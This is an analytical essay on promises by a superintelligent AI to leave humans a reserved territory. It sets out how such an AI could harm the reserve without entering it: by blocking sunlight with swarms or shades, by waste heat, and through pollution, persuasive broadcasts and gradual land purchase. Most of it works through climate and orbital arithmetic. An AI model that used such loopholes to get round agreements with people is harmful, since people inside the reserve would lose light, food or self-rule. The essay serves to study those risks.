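# Territories Reserved for Humans, and Harm from a Superintelligent AI That Crosses Their Borders Without Entry

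## What a territorial guarantee promises

A territorial guarantee is a commitment by a superintelligent AI to leave a defined territory, the reserve, to humans. The reserve can be the whole Earth or only part of it. A superintelligent AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans at almost every task. Nobody has negotiated such a guarantee. The idea comes from robotics, books about the future of AI, and essays on internet forums, whose writers ask how humans might go on living their own lives once machines have overtaken them.

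The simplest territorial guarantee promises that the AI will stay out of the reserve. But the AI's activity outside the reserve can harm the people inside through five channels: sunlight, heat, atmosphere, information and trade. How well a guarantee protects them depends on whether it covers these channels as well as entry.

### Why a border appeals

A territorial guarantee is an outcome term, a clause that promises a state of the world people can observe rather than a way of behaving. People at the border can report whether there are machines in the reserve without understanding how the AI thinks. By contrast, a promise to respect human values is hard to check, because people would first have to agree on what it requires and then judge the conduct of a mind whose reasoning they cannot follow.

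Other ways of holding an AI to an agreement depend much more on technical understanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes ways states could check one another's AI projects, but acknowledges that they are unlikely to be robust against superintelligent capabilities. It mainly considers cheating by a determined, well-funded government, and a superintelligent AI would be better at cheating than any government. Guarding a border is easier than inspecting software, although very small machines could make even entry hard to detect.

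In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) uses the economist Thomas Schelling's notion of a focal point, a conspicuous stopping place that both sides of a conflict recognise. Schelling's example is an island, because an attack across water is unmistakable, while an advance over open land is a matter of degree. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs lack such points, partly because an AI may hold no territory of its own and may run on computers inside human cities. One remedy he considers is to create a state for AI systems, in Antarctica for instance, so that its borders can serve as a focal point for peace. This would reverse the usual territorial guarantee by reserving a place for AIs and leaving the rest to humans.

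The appeal of a border like the shoreline of Schelling's island doesn't extend to dimmer sunlight or warmer air, which are matters of degree. No natural boundary separates a 1% loss of sunlight from a 2% loss, so the parties would have to choose a limit and write it down.

### What the proposals reserve

The fullest early version comes from *The Age of Robots* (1993), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040 and fully automated companies to take over production. Humans would live on the taxes these companies paid. They would also keep the vote, one of the very few advantages he thought they would retain, and use it to write the laws that bind the companies. Voters would build those laws into the companies' decision-making, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities, and the need for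 enormous research projects, would then push the boldest work off the planet.

People on Earth could perfect their biology within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted more, such as to become a robot, would have to give up legal standing as a human, along with the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get a payment large enough to set up a home in space, where growth has no legal limit.

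Moravec's reserve is therefore the whole planet. Robots serve people everywhere on it, and he banishes only superintelligence that grows without restraint. Human voters set these limits by law, so no AI promises anything. The protection is weakest in space, where former humans have no mandatory law from the start, and companies whose parent firms have failed rewrite themselves until their built-in laws hardly matter. To counter this, Moravec's "police" clauses commit law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws together, by withholding services or by force, and he suggested that voters might extend these clauses to the defence of the planet. But the defenders would come from what he calls Earth's tame economy, and he expected the frontier to develop faster, with some of its inhabitants reaching the size of planets. Beyond that he relied on the value of a good reputation among immortal beings,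 which is an argument about whether an AI has reason to keep its word.

Moravec also wrote in the essay that the Moon may be off limits, especially to enterprises that change its appearance. Such a rule would go further than keeping dangerous growth at a distance, because nobody lives on the Moon and the rule would protect the view from Earth.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sets out twelve scenarios for the world after advanced AI. In the one he calls libertarian utopia, the Earth's land is divided into three kinds of zones. Machine zones hold giant factories and computing facilities and have no biological life. In mixed zones, humans live among robots, uploaded minds and hybrids. Residents of the human-only zones ban machines with general intelligence at or above the human level, as well as technologically enhanced people. The many superintelligent AIs have agreed on a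 single rule, the protection of private property. The human-only zones grew out of that rule when groups of humans banded together early on and forbade the sale of property in their zones to non-humans.

Tegmark calls the economy of these zones "rather decoupled" from that of the machines, so that the machines have little effect on the people there apart from an occasional useful technology. As economics this is plausible, because in his scenario the machines need nothing that these people sell. As physics it does not follow. The machine zones are enormous, they run colossal computations, and they share an atmosphere with the humans next door. Tegmark's own doubts lie elsewhere. He asks why the balance of power among the AIs should last for millennia, why they should respect the property of people they do not need, and whether they might talk those people into lifting the ban on land sales.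 (He also imagines an Earth split into sectors for different tastes, from religious to hedonistic, under one benevolent AI. Humans there have a choice of places to live but no reserve, since the AI enforces the rules in every sector.)

The smallest proposal comes from a satirical forum post, which offers terms of surrender under which the AI gets the universe and humans get Iceland. One reply objects that the AI probably wants Iceland, because cold weather makes it cheap to cool computers, and suggests Cuba or Madagascar instead. The post also asks whether humans would need fishing rights in the surrounding waters. That is a fair question, because Iceland covers only about 0.02% of the Earth's surface and its people depend on sea and air that extend far beyond any border around it.

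The forum essay *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes a larger reserve, with either the Earth or the whole Solar System walled off and kept for humans forever. It assumes that humans have already made AI safe and must decide what to do with the universe. It argues that people who fear replacement will reason badly about that decision, and that a secure home would free them to think while taking up only one star system out of perhaps a septillion. The essay treats the two options as nearly equivalent, but they differ importantly in that only the Solar System reserve contains the Sun.

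*Stratified Utopia*, another forum essay, describes a cosmos arranged in shells, with recognisable human life in the innermost and increasingly strange uses of matter farther out. Its author gives such an outcome about a 5% chance. Firewalls would stop information from flowing inward, because outsiders could change what the people inside want by offering trades, presenting arguments or just broadcasting their existence.

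All of these arrangements depend on somebody's law, promise or decision, but *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* argues that separation would happen by itself. Value that flows into a superintelligent AI's economy would not return to human markets in any recognisable form, and the AI's transactions would be too fast and complex for humans to take part in. The AI would increasingly want resources that mean nothing to people. Trade between the two sides would dwindle, and the AI would move its installations to orbit, the deep ocean and asteroids, while humans went on farming, making crafts and caring for one another. Later generations might feel as if superintelligence had never happened. On this view, forcing the AI to stay inside human markets is the dangerous course, because it makes both sides compete for the same things.

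One reader thought it at least as likely that the AI would blot out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain computing power, and only then learn how to do without such measures. Another objection was that an AI that starts on Earth would find materials harder to get in space. The essay's author conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous and that the model fails if the AI runs short of resources early on. But the author still held that Earth is a poor target because it has only 0.0003% of the Solar System's mass-energy, so humans need only make it slightly harder to take apart than everything else.

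That reply covers an AI that wants the Earth's matter, but not one that wants sunlight or has heat to get rid of. An AI that never traded with humans could still share a sky with them, and it would lose no trade if its installations harmed them.

### Entry and effects

Entry is the physical arrival of the AI's machines or agents inside the reserve. A ban on entry makes their presence the only breach. A ban on effects makes certain changes inside the reserve a breach, wherever the AI's machines happen to be. One example for each channel shows how far apart the two promises are:

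- **Sunlight.** The AI builds a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and the days on Earth grow dimmer. No collector comes within millions of kilometres of the planet.
- **Heat.** Computers outside a regional reserve give off waste heat, the heat into which nearly all the energy used by machines finally turns. The air and sea around the reserve grow warmer.
- **Atmosphere.** A factory beyond the border releases a toxic gas, and the wind carries it in.
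- **Information.** The AI broadcasts messages so persuasive that voters in the reserve adopt the policies it prefers.
- **Trade.** The AI buys land from willing owners, one plot at a time, until little of the reserve is left.

The AI can do all five without violating a ban on entry. In the trade case, it may not have wronged anyone in the usual sense, because every seller agreed to the sale.

A ban on effects needs more drafting than a ban on entry. The parties must fix a baseline against which to measure change and a threshold at which a change breaches the guarantee. To protect sunlight, for example, they might take the average of the past thirty years as the baseline and allow a deviation of a small fraction of a percent. A threshold of zero would be useless, since instruments have errors and almost any large activity disturbs its surroundings a little. The parties also need attribution,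 which means showing that the AI, rather than nature or other humans, caused the change. Human law has long had tests for how much damage a neighbour may cause without entry, and these are the obvious models.

A clause on temperature or sunlight is still an outcome term, because people can read a thermometer without understanding the AI. But compliance is less clear-cut than with a ban on entry, where people can check whether anything has landed. Independent judgement is even harder to write into such a clause, because no instrument measures how far a population's opinions are its own.

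### A planet and a region

If the reserve is the whole Earth, its border lies in space. Any AI factory or data centre on the ground then counts as entry, so a ban on entry already prevents most harm through heat and changes to the atmosphere. The AI could still block sunlight or cause harm through information and trade. The parties would also have to settle how high the reserve reaches, whether it includes satellites in low orbit, and what status the Moon has. If humans sold the AI even one piece of land, machines would be on the planet lawfully and the human reserve would be only a region of it.

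A regional reserve shares its air and oceans with the AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long enough to mix around the globe, so no country can keep its own concentration, and winds and currents carry heat across borders. An AI that promises to leave Iceland's climate unchanged is therefore limiting what it does on the other 99.98% of the Earth's surface. A full ban on physical effects in even a small reserve would likewise limit the AI's activity everywhere on the planet.

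The two promises also differ in whom they protect. A guarantee for the whole Earth covers everyone on it. Under a regional guarantee, people outside the reserve must move there or live without one, and a country the size of Iceland could take in only a small fraction of humanity.

### The Earth's energy balance

Three of the five channels are physical, and all three affect the Earth's energy budget. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts of sunlight pass through every square metre that faces the Sun directly. The Earth intercepts this light as a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, but its surface is a sphere of area 4πR². The average over the whole globe, day and night, is therefore a quarter of 1,361, or about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²). Clouds, ice, air and ground reflect about 100 W/m² back to space, and the planet absorbs the remaining 240 or so.

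To hold a steady temperature, the Earth must send the same 240 W/m² back out as infrared radiation. Radiative forcing is a change in the energy the Earth gains or loses, in watts per square metre, averaged over its surface. Adding greenhouse gas causes a positive forcing because less heat escapes, and a shade between the Earth and the Sun causes a negative one. Over the Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres, a forcing of 1 W/m² is about 510 trillion watts.

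A positive forcing leaves the planet with an energy surplus. The surface warms and radiates more, which shrinks the surplus until the energy budget balances again at a higher temperature. This relationship is N = F − λT, where N is the remaining imbalance, F the forcing, T the warming so far, and λ the extra energy the Earth sheds for each degree of warming. At the new equilibrium N is zero, so T = F/λ.

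The standard values come from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter in the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m². The best estimate of the eventual warming is 3 °C, so λ is about 1.3 W/m² per degree, and each watt per square metre eventually causes roughly 0.76 °C of warming.

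Most of that warming comes from feedbacks. If the Earth were a simple radiating body that absorbs 240 W/m², a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm it by only about 1 °C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Changes in clouds probably add to the warming, but they are also the largest source of uncertainty. Forster and colleagues give a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for a doubling and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. They could not rule out values above 5 °C, but a value below 1.5 °C is almost certainly wrong.

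The oceans delay this warming. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years. By then the warming is about 1.8 °C (likely 1.4 to 2.2 °C), with the rest still to come. Scaling these results proportionally gives the following conversions.

| Forcing | Final warming, best estimate | Likely range | Warming after a steady 70-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 W/m² | 0.4 °C | 0.3–0.5 °C | 0.2 °C |
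| 1 W/m² | 0.8 °C | 0.6–1.0 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 2.4 W/m² (1% of absorbed sunlight) | 1.8 °C | 1.5–2.4 °C | 1.1 °C |
| 3.93 W/m² (doubled carbon dioxide) | 3.0 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | 1.8 °C |

A negative forcing of the same size brings roughly the same number of degrees of cooling.

The equation can be roughly checked against the industrial era. Forster and colleagues put the total human forcing between 1750 and 2019 at 2.72 W/m² and the warming it caused at 1.29 °C. With λ at 1.3, the equation gives an imbalance of about 1.0 W/m². Measurements of heat building up in the Earth system, nine tenths of it in the ocean, gave 0.79 W/m² for 2006 to 2018, with a very likely range of 0.52 to 1.06. The equation's result is near the top of that range, partly because it uses the forcing for 2019, which was larger than in earlier years. The planet also seems to have shed heat somewhat more readily so far than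 it will later, as the pattern of warming across the oceans shifts.

The conversion works for changes of a few watts. The feedbacks depend on temperature and amplify more strongly in a warmer world, so multiplying by 0.76 would not reliably predict the effect of losing half the sunlight. The conversion also gives a global average. A single region has no closed budget of this kind, since winds and currents can bring it more heat, or take away more, than its own share of the forcing would suggest.

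## Blocked or altered sunlight

The Sun shines in every direction, and only a tiny part of its light reaches the Earth. At the Earth's distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, catches a disc of that light with area πR², so its share is R²/4d². With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, the share is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. That is still about 173,000 trillion watts, thousands of times the power that humanity uses.

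The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He estimates that leaving a hole in a Dyson swarm for the Earth would mean a superintelligent AI giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, like $77 out of $170 billion, and argues that an AI with no fondness for anything on Earth would keep the $77. Whether it would depends on its motives. The figure is correct for the share of sunlight that the Earth receives, but the hole would have to take up a far larger fraction of the swarm to let that light through, because the Sun is a disc and not a point.

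### A shade between the Earth and the Sun

The simplest way to dim the Earth is to keep something between it and the Sun. An object can stay there at the L1 point, about 1.5 million km from the Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth lets it orbit the Sun in step with the Earth. L1 is about four times as far away as the Moon, so no likely definition of a reserve would include it.

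*Deflective Sunshades* (Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues, 2026), a design study from the European Space Agency, gives the radius of the shade as R☉ × (r/d) × √f, where R☉ is the Sun's radius, r the distance from the Earth to the shade, d the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and f the fraction of sunlight to block. A disc 7,000 km in radius at L1 would just cover the Sun as seen from the Earth. Blocking 1% takes 1% of that disc's area, so the shade needs a radius of about 700 km and an area of about 1.5 million km², roughly the size of Mongolia. From the ground it would look like a dark spot a tenth as wide as the Sun. People in different places would see the spot on different parts of the Sun's face, but nearly all of them would lose the same 1% of sunlight. A shade at L1 therefore cannot dim the rest of the Earth without also dimming a regional reserve.

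A real shade would have to be bigger, because sunlight pushes on it. To balance the push, it must sit closer to the Sun, where it takes a larger disc to hide the same part of the Sun's face. Marazzato and colleagues put the best position at 2.36 million km from the Earth for a shade that blocks 1.7% of sunlight. As a flat mirror, it would have a radius of 1,430 km and a mass of about 280 million tonnes. A black disc that sheds its heat mostly from the back is pushed less and could weigh 48 million tonnes.

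The IPCC's best estimates imply that a 1% loss of sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by about 1.8 °C. Published estimates for sunshades are lower. In the energy-balance model that Marazzato and colleagues adopt, cancelling 2 °C of warming takes a 1.7% reduction in sunlight, or about 1.2 °C for each percent. A report by the Planetary Sunshade Institute, a nonprofit, gives 1 °C for 1%, according to a news article in *Nature* (2026). The estimates may differ partly because the full cooling takes centuries. Climate models also tend to show less cooling from a watt of lost sunlight than warming from a watt of added greenhouse forcing. The 1.8 °C figure is therefore probably high, and 1 to 1.8 °C is a fair range.

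According to Daily Baltic's *Scientists outline satellite sunshade to cool Earth* (2026), the institute's leading design uses more than 5,000 rotating craft, each 40 km wide with paper-thin blades, and about 70 million tonnes of material. Much of the material would come from the Moon. The institute thinks construction could become viable in 20 to 40 years, while the climate scientist Daniele Visioni told *Nature* that he would not call it feasible before the end of the century. Both estimates are for construction by humans. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, imagines construction machines that start at one tonne a year and double their output annually. They would pass 70 million tonnes in about 26 years, and a superintelligent AI might start with far more than one tonne.

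Dust would also block sunlight. *Dimming the Sun (DimSun) Using Controllable Dust Cloud to Reduce Solar Insolation*, a NASA concept study by Bandyopadhyay, proposes a cloud of hollow particles at L1 to cut sunlight by 1.16%. An earlier scheme without active control would have needed fresh dust every 100 days. An AI that ground up asteroids near L1 could therefore dim sunlight on Earth by accident, though the effect would fade within months after the AI stopped.

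### Larger losses of sunlight

The conversion from watts to degrees holds for dimming of a few percent at most. At its coldest, the last ice age was about 6 °C colder than the preindustrial climate, with ice sheets over Canada and Scandinavia. At 1 to 1.8 °C of cooling per percent of sunlight lost, a loss of between 3% and 6% would eventually cool the planet by 6 °C.

Beyond this, ice starts to drive the cooling. Snow and sea ice reflect much more light than open water, so each advance of the ice cools the planet and causes a further advance. Once the ice reaches low enough latitudes, the process sustains itself until the oceans freeze over at the equator. In the simple models of the late 1960s, this took a loss of only 2% to 5% of sunlight. In modern climate models, which simulate moving air and oceans, it takes a loss of roughly 6% to 10% with today's continents and roughly today's carbon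 dioxide. The modern estimates vary mainly because the models treat sea ice and clouds differently.

| Sunlight lost | Area of a shade at L1 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 million km² | 0.1–0.2 °C of cooling |
| 1% | 1.5 million km² | 1–1.8 °C of cooling |
| 5% | 8 million km² | Cooling on the scale of an ice age, possibly more |
| 10% | 15 million km² | Global glaciation in most models |
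| 100% | 150 million km² | Darkness, then a frozen surface |

A shade smaller than Russia could thus freeze the whole Earth, and removing the shade would not thaw it. An ice-covered planet reflects about 60% of its sunlight and absorbs about 136 W/m², which would keep it at about −52 °C without a greenhouse effect. The faint greenhouse effect of a frozen Earth adds some warmth, but not enough to melt the ice. When the Earth froze over in the past, volcanoes probably needed millions of years to release enough carbon dioxide to thaw it. No penalty or repair after such a breach would help anyone, so a guarantee has to set its threshold far below the danger point. A limit of 0.1% would leave a wide margin.

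### Why a swarm cannot simply leave a hole

An AI may dim the Earth deliberately by building a sunshade, or as a by-product of building a Dyson swarm. If the swarm's collectors circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and are spread evenly in all directions, capturing 1% of the Sun's output also blocks 1% of the Earth's sunlight. Harry estimates that collectors for 1% of the output, made of foil half a millimetre thick, would use only 0.7% of Mercury's mass, and that a swarm of this kind could be built within decades.

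The obvious remedy is to leave a gap in the swarm that points at the Earth. The calculations in this subsection and the next are original, use only the sizes of the Sun and the Earth and the distance between them, and assume circular orbits.

People on Earth receive light from the whole face of the Sun, which is 109 times as wide as the Earth. Daylight stays full only if every straight line between the Sun's face and the Earth is clear. These lines fill a corridor that narrows from the Sun's radius of 696,000 km to the Earth's 6,371 km. Halfway, at 0.5 AU (an astronomical unit, or AU, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the corridor still has a radius of about 350,000 km. A hole there just wide enough for the whole Earth to be visible from the Sun's center would have a radius of 3,200 km. If sunlight reached the Earth only through that hole, people would see less than a ten-thousandth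 of the Sun's face, and noon would be about as bright as dusk.

| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Radius of the clear corridor | Corridor as a share of the whole sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047 AU (10 solar radii) | 660,000 km | 1 part in 440 |
| 0.1 AU | 630,000 km | 1 part in 2,300 |
| 0.5 AU | 350,000 km | 1 part in 180,000 |
| 0.8 AU | 140,000 km | 1 part in 2.8 million |

At 0.5 AU, the hole takes up about 12,000 times as large a share of the sphere as the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Yudkowsky's argument. That share is still small, and leaving the hole empty would be easy if the collectors could hold still.

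But the collectors orbit the Sun, and a collector at 0.5 AU completes an orbit in 129 days, while the corridor follows the Earth around once a year. A collector in the plane of the Earth's orbit therefore catches up with the corridor about every 200 days and takes some seven hours to cross it. Tilting its orbit doesn't avoid the problem. The plane of every orbit passes through the Sun, so a tilted circular orbit still crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each trip. To keep its collectors out of the whole band that the corridor sweeps in a year, an AI would have to give up every circular orbit inside the Earth's.

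A solid shell around the Sun that turned once a year could keep a hole aligned with the Earth, but the astronomer Wright (2020) explains why nobody should expect such a shell. A star's gravity pulls equally in all directions on a uniform shell around it, so nothing holds the shell in place, and the slightest push would send it drifting into the star. Its material would also buckle under the strain. Freeman Dyson, the physicist these structures are named after, called a solid shell mechanically impossible and had in mind a loose swarm of separate objects.

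### Ways to keep the corridor clear

An AI could choose orbits in which collectors cross the plane of the Earth's orbit only when the Earth is elsewhere. This is possible at 0.63 AU because a collector there goes round the Sun exactly twice a year, so it crosses the plane on the same dates every year. In an evenly filled swarm at this distance, about 0.6% of the positions would have to stay empty. At 0.48 AU, where a collector completes three orbits a year, about 1.6% would. Those losses are small, but they are millions of times larger than the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The AI would lose less by keeping the collectors in those positions and turning them edge-on to the Sun for the few hours of each crossing.

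Timing works only as long as the AI keeps steering the swarm, because the pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly shift the dates. Harry doubts that anyone could maintain a large swarm for very long periods, because it needs constant guidance to prevent a cascade of collisions. Such a cascade would turn the swarm into debris on all kinds of orbits, and the debris would cross the corridor at random. The Earth could lose its light through the AI's negligence or failure long after the AI had designed the swarm to spare it.

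Collectors that don't orbit avoid the crossings. The pressure of sunlight can hold up a thin enough sheet against the Sun's gravity, so that it hovers over one spot. At any distance from the Sun, the sheet must weigh no more than about 0.8 grams per square metre if it absorbs the light, or 1.5 grams if it reflects it. Office paper weighs about 80 grams per square metre. Hovering sheets could stay north and south of the Earth's orbital plane and leave a permanent open band between them. At 0.5 AU the band would take up about 0.5% of the sphere. But a sheet that turned the wrong way would lose its support and fall, and all the machinery on board would have to fit within the same weight limit.

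The AI could also build beyond the Earth's orbit, where no collector would come between the Sun and the Earth. The swarm would then radiate some heat back inward as infrared. It would also need far more material, since a sphere at 2 AU has 16 times the area of one at 0.5 AU. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, finds that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot swarm close to the star. Mercury, a convenient source of metal, is also close to the Sun. An AI that cares only about efficiency would thus tend to build where its collectors block the Earth's light and where the corridor takes up the largest share of the sphere.

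### The same heat without the light

Wright points out that a Dyson swarm in a steady state radiates away all the energy it receives, whatever it does with that energy in between. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would therefore still send about 1,361 watts through each square metre at the Earth's distance, but as infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a study of how astronomers might find such swarms around other stars, describes a complete one at about 1 AU as glowing like a body at a few hundred kelvin. By an original calculation, a swarm at 0.5 AU that sheds its heat outward would run at about 560 kelvin (290 °C), and its glow would be invisible to the human eye.

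This infrared would keep the Earth from freezing. The planet reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it but would absorb nearly all of the infrared. Treated as a simple radiating body, it would settle at about 5 °C, compared with today's average of about 15 °C. The AI could restore today's average by aiming about 15% more heat at the Earth. Even at the same average temperature, the weather would change, because much of the infrared would warm the upper air instead of the ground.

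People would feel warmth from a region of sky 60 degrees across, and the sky would be black at noon. Plants use light with wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres for photosynthesis, and about 37% of the Sun's energy lies in this range. A swarm at 560 kelvin would emit less than one part in a trillion of its energy in this range. Even a swarm at 10 solar radii, at about 1,800 kelvin and glowing like a candle flame, would emit less than half a percent there. Crops would fail everywhere at once. The oxygen in the air would last for centuries or longer, so people would starve well before they had trouble breathing.

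A guarantee of stable temperature would permit all of these changes to sunlight, and so would a guarantee of a fixed number of watts per square metre that did not specify wavelengths. To protect sunlight, a guarantee has to set a baseline and a threshold for each band of the spectrum, from ultraviolet to near infrared. Instruments that measure sunlight by wavelength already exist.

Harry's paper inadvertently illustrates a gap in even this kind of clause. It proposes blocking the Sun completely in the distant future, as the Sun grows brighter, and lighting the Earth with lasers instead. Fusion reactors floating in the atmosphere of a giant planet would power a laser array 15 km wide, and relay stations on the Earth's orbit would steer the beam. The lasers would imitate the natural spectrum but leave out part of the ultraviolet, including the UV-B that human skin needs to make vitamin D. An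 AI could add the missing ultraviolet and meet every number in a clause on the spectrum, but people would then depend on light that the AI could turn off. To rule this out, the guarantee would have to specify light that comes directly from the Sun.

### Light at night

More light can also do harm. The company Reflect Orbital wants to sell sunlight after dark by reflecting it down from satellites. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved the company's first test mirror, Eärendil-1. Dickinson (2026), in *FCC Approves First Launch for Space Reflector Constellation*, describes a reflector 18 metres on each side and a plan for more than 50,000 of them in low orbit by 2035. O'Connell (2026), in *We're shooting mirrors into space to block the sun*, reports that a fleet of that size would make the night sky three to four times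 brighter. Menon (2026), in *Reflect Orbital faces criticism over plans to reflect sunlight from space*, reports that environmental groups and astronomers warned of damage to wildlife and astronomy after a night demonstration in California.

Light from opposite edges of the Sun reaches a mirror at slightly different angles, so even a perfect flat mirror at an altitude of 600 km spreads its light over a patch at least 5.6 km wide. An 18-metre mirror would light this patch a few times as brightly as a full moon, and matching full sunlight would take about 76,000 such mirrors aimed at the same patch. Air also scatters the light, so a mirror that serves a city next to a regional reserve would brighten the night inside the reserve.

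Fifty thousand mirrors of this size would add a trivial amount of heat, less than a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre averaged over the globe. A guarantee that sets only a minimum for sunlight, or only a yearly average, would not cover the mirrors. People and animals also depend on darkness, so the baseline has to include the night.

### Satellites as sunshades

SpaceX, Amazon and Blue Origin have together asked the FCC for permission to launch more than a million data-centre satellites over the next ten years, most of them for SpaceX, according to Ifeng's *SpaceX Wants to Send a Million AI Satellites into Space* (2026). Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) gives the first model a span of about 70 metres and an average computing load of 120 kilowatts. Such a satellite needs very roughly 500 square metres of solar panel, so a million would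 carry about 500 km². Only about 0.1 km² of panels were in Earth orbit when Wright wrote in 2023.

The fleet would block very little sunlight. Its area of 500 square kilometres is 0.0004% of the Earth's disc, and the cooling would be less than a thousandth of a degree even if every satellite stayed in front of the Sun all the time. The total panel area would have to double at least eleven more times to block 1% of sunlight by accident. However, satellites near the Earth could block that much on purpose. *A LEO-Based Solar-Shade System to Mitigate Global Warming* (2015) proposes rings of thin film 1,500 to 4,000 km up that would block about 1% of sunlight. Whether such rings count as entry depends on how high the reserve extends.

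Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has suggested using satellites for this purpose. In August 2026 he wrote that "sentient satellites" could solve global warming for about a billion years by shading the Earth. *Nature* could not tell whether he was serious. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Warns Clean Energy Alone Won't Stop Earth's Climate Crisis* (2026), he was replying to a post that called a superintelligent Dyson swarm the most practical way to cool the planet, and he proposed launching the satellites from the Moon towards the Lagrange points, which include L1. In November 2025 he had described an AI-controlled constellation that would make "tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching the Earth, as Business Today's *Elon Musk's next frontier* (2025) reports.

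Humans might well want a shade like this, and a guarantee that kept sunlight at its past average would forbid it. The parties could allow dimming that the people of the reserve request, but they would have to decide who speaks for those people and how quickly the AI must obey an order to stop. If carbon dioxide kept rising while the shade was in place, suddenly removing the shade would, within a decade or two, bring back much of the warming it had prevented. An AI that ran the shade could then harm the reserve by ending a service that the guarantee never required.

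## Waste heat from computation

Computers on the ground warm the Earth because the electricity that flows into their chips turns to heat almost at once. The signals they send out carry a negligible share of the energy. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts therefore releases about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs.

Better chips do more computing for the same heat, up to a limit set by physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that today's logic operations typically release 100,000 times that minimum. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that chips could become about 3 million times more efficient. Its estimate is for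 whole arithmetic operations and assumes that each one erases ten bits. If an AI's computing doubled every year and chip efficiency kept pace, its heat would stay level for about 21 years, until chips reached that limit. But an AI that wants as much computing as possible would use each gain to compute more, so its heat would depend only on how much power it could get.

### Which power sources add heat

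Replacing coal with clean energy stops the carbon dioxide emissions, but computation still produces waste heat. A power source adds heat to the Earth if its energy would otherwise have stayed underground, inside atoms or out in space, and only moves heat around if that energy would have warmed the planet anyway.

| Power source | Where the energy would have gone | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
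|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Stayed locked in atoms | About 3 watts |
| Coal and gas | Stayed underground | About 2–3 watts, plus the greenhouse effect |
| Solar power beamed down from orbit | Missed the Earth | Slightly over 1 watt |
| Solar panels on pale desert | Partly back to space | About 1 watt |
| Solar panels on dark sea | Into the sea | About zero |
| Wind and hydropower | Turned to heat through friction | About zero |

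A nuclear plant turns about a third of its reactor's heat into electricity and releases the rest on site. The electricity becomes heat wherever someone uses it.

The heat added by solar power depends on the surface the panels cover. A panel absorbs about 90% of the light that falls on it. Open water absorbs about the same share, so panels over water add little heat. Desert sand absorbs about 65%. Where sunlight averages 250 W/m², a panel laid on sand absorbs some 60 watts more per square metre than the sand did, and delivers about 50 watts of electricity. The air would have absorbed some of the light the sand reflected, so the extra heat is roughly one watt for each watt of electricity.

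Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate less heating. In their model, the extra heat from solar power is at most 30% of the power, because the Earth reflects 30% of its sunlight and panels can add heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise be reflected. But they count all the absorbed sunlight as useful power. If panels turn 25% of it into electricity, their formula gives 1.2 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because both only redirect heat that is already there. That is true of wind and of panels at sea, but not of panels in the desert, where sunlight is strongest and where an AI might well build first.

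Even solar panels that add no heat overall move heat from where they stand to where the AI uses the electricity. A data centre next to a regional reserve warms its surroundings by the same amount whatever powers it.

### From 20 terawatts to the heat limit

Humanity uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, an average of 20 trillion watts (TW). Spread over the Earth's whole surface, this is 0.04 W/m², about 1.5% of the total human forcing, and it causes around 0.03 °C of warming. All data centres together use roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their heat averages about 0.0001 W/m² over the same area.

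A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring waste heat to 3.9 W/m², the same as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. By the IPCC's best estimate, that would eventually cause about 3 °C of warming. The forcing would last only as long as the machines ran, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the air for centuries. An AI could also cancel the forcing with a sunshade that blocks about 1.6% of sunlight, and a clause that limited only temperature would permit both the heat and the shade.

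Balbi and Lingam ask how long a civilisation could go on increasing its energy use before its own heat made the planet uninhabitable. They add the waste heat Q, in watts per square metre, to the sunlight that the planet absorbs, and let the surface warm until it radiates the total. The warming is then

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^¼ − 1],

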